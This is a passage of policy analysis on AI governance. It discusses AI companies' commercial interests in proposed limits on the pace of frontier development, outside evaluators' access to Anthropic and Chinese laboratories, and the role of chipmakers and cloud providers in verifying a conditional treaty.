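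Those interests are large. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk welcomed the plan. A speed limit could protect whichever company is ahead when it starts, and the choice of measure also matters commercially. A low compute threshold would cover more developers, while a limit on pretraining loss would leave room for those that rely on reinforcement learning. The proposals may still be sound, and Anthropic's threshold would restrict Anthropic itself, but these interests mean that governments need their own experts to check the companies' figures.

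Laboratories can help negotiators most by giving outside evaluators access. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. If Chinese laboratories accepted similar evaluators under the Chinese government's authority, each side could at least ask the other for its evaluators' findings. Neither would have to admit foreign inspectors, but each would have to decide how far to trust the other's evaluators.

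Chipmakers and cloud providers would do much of the routine verification under the conditional treaty. Chipmakers would report their sales, and cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would identify their customers and report how much computation they used. Negotiators would need these companies' advice on what their records can reliably show, which the companies could give in writing to every delegation. They could also help draft the technical annexes. The companies do not need seats in the small group where governments trade concessions, and governments without AI laboratories would have good reason to object to their presence there.
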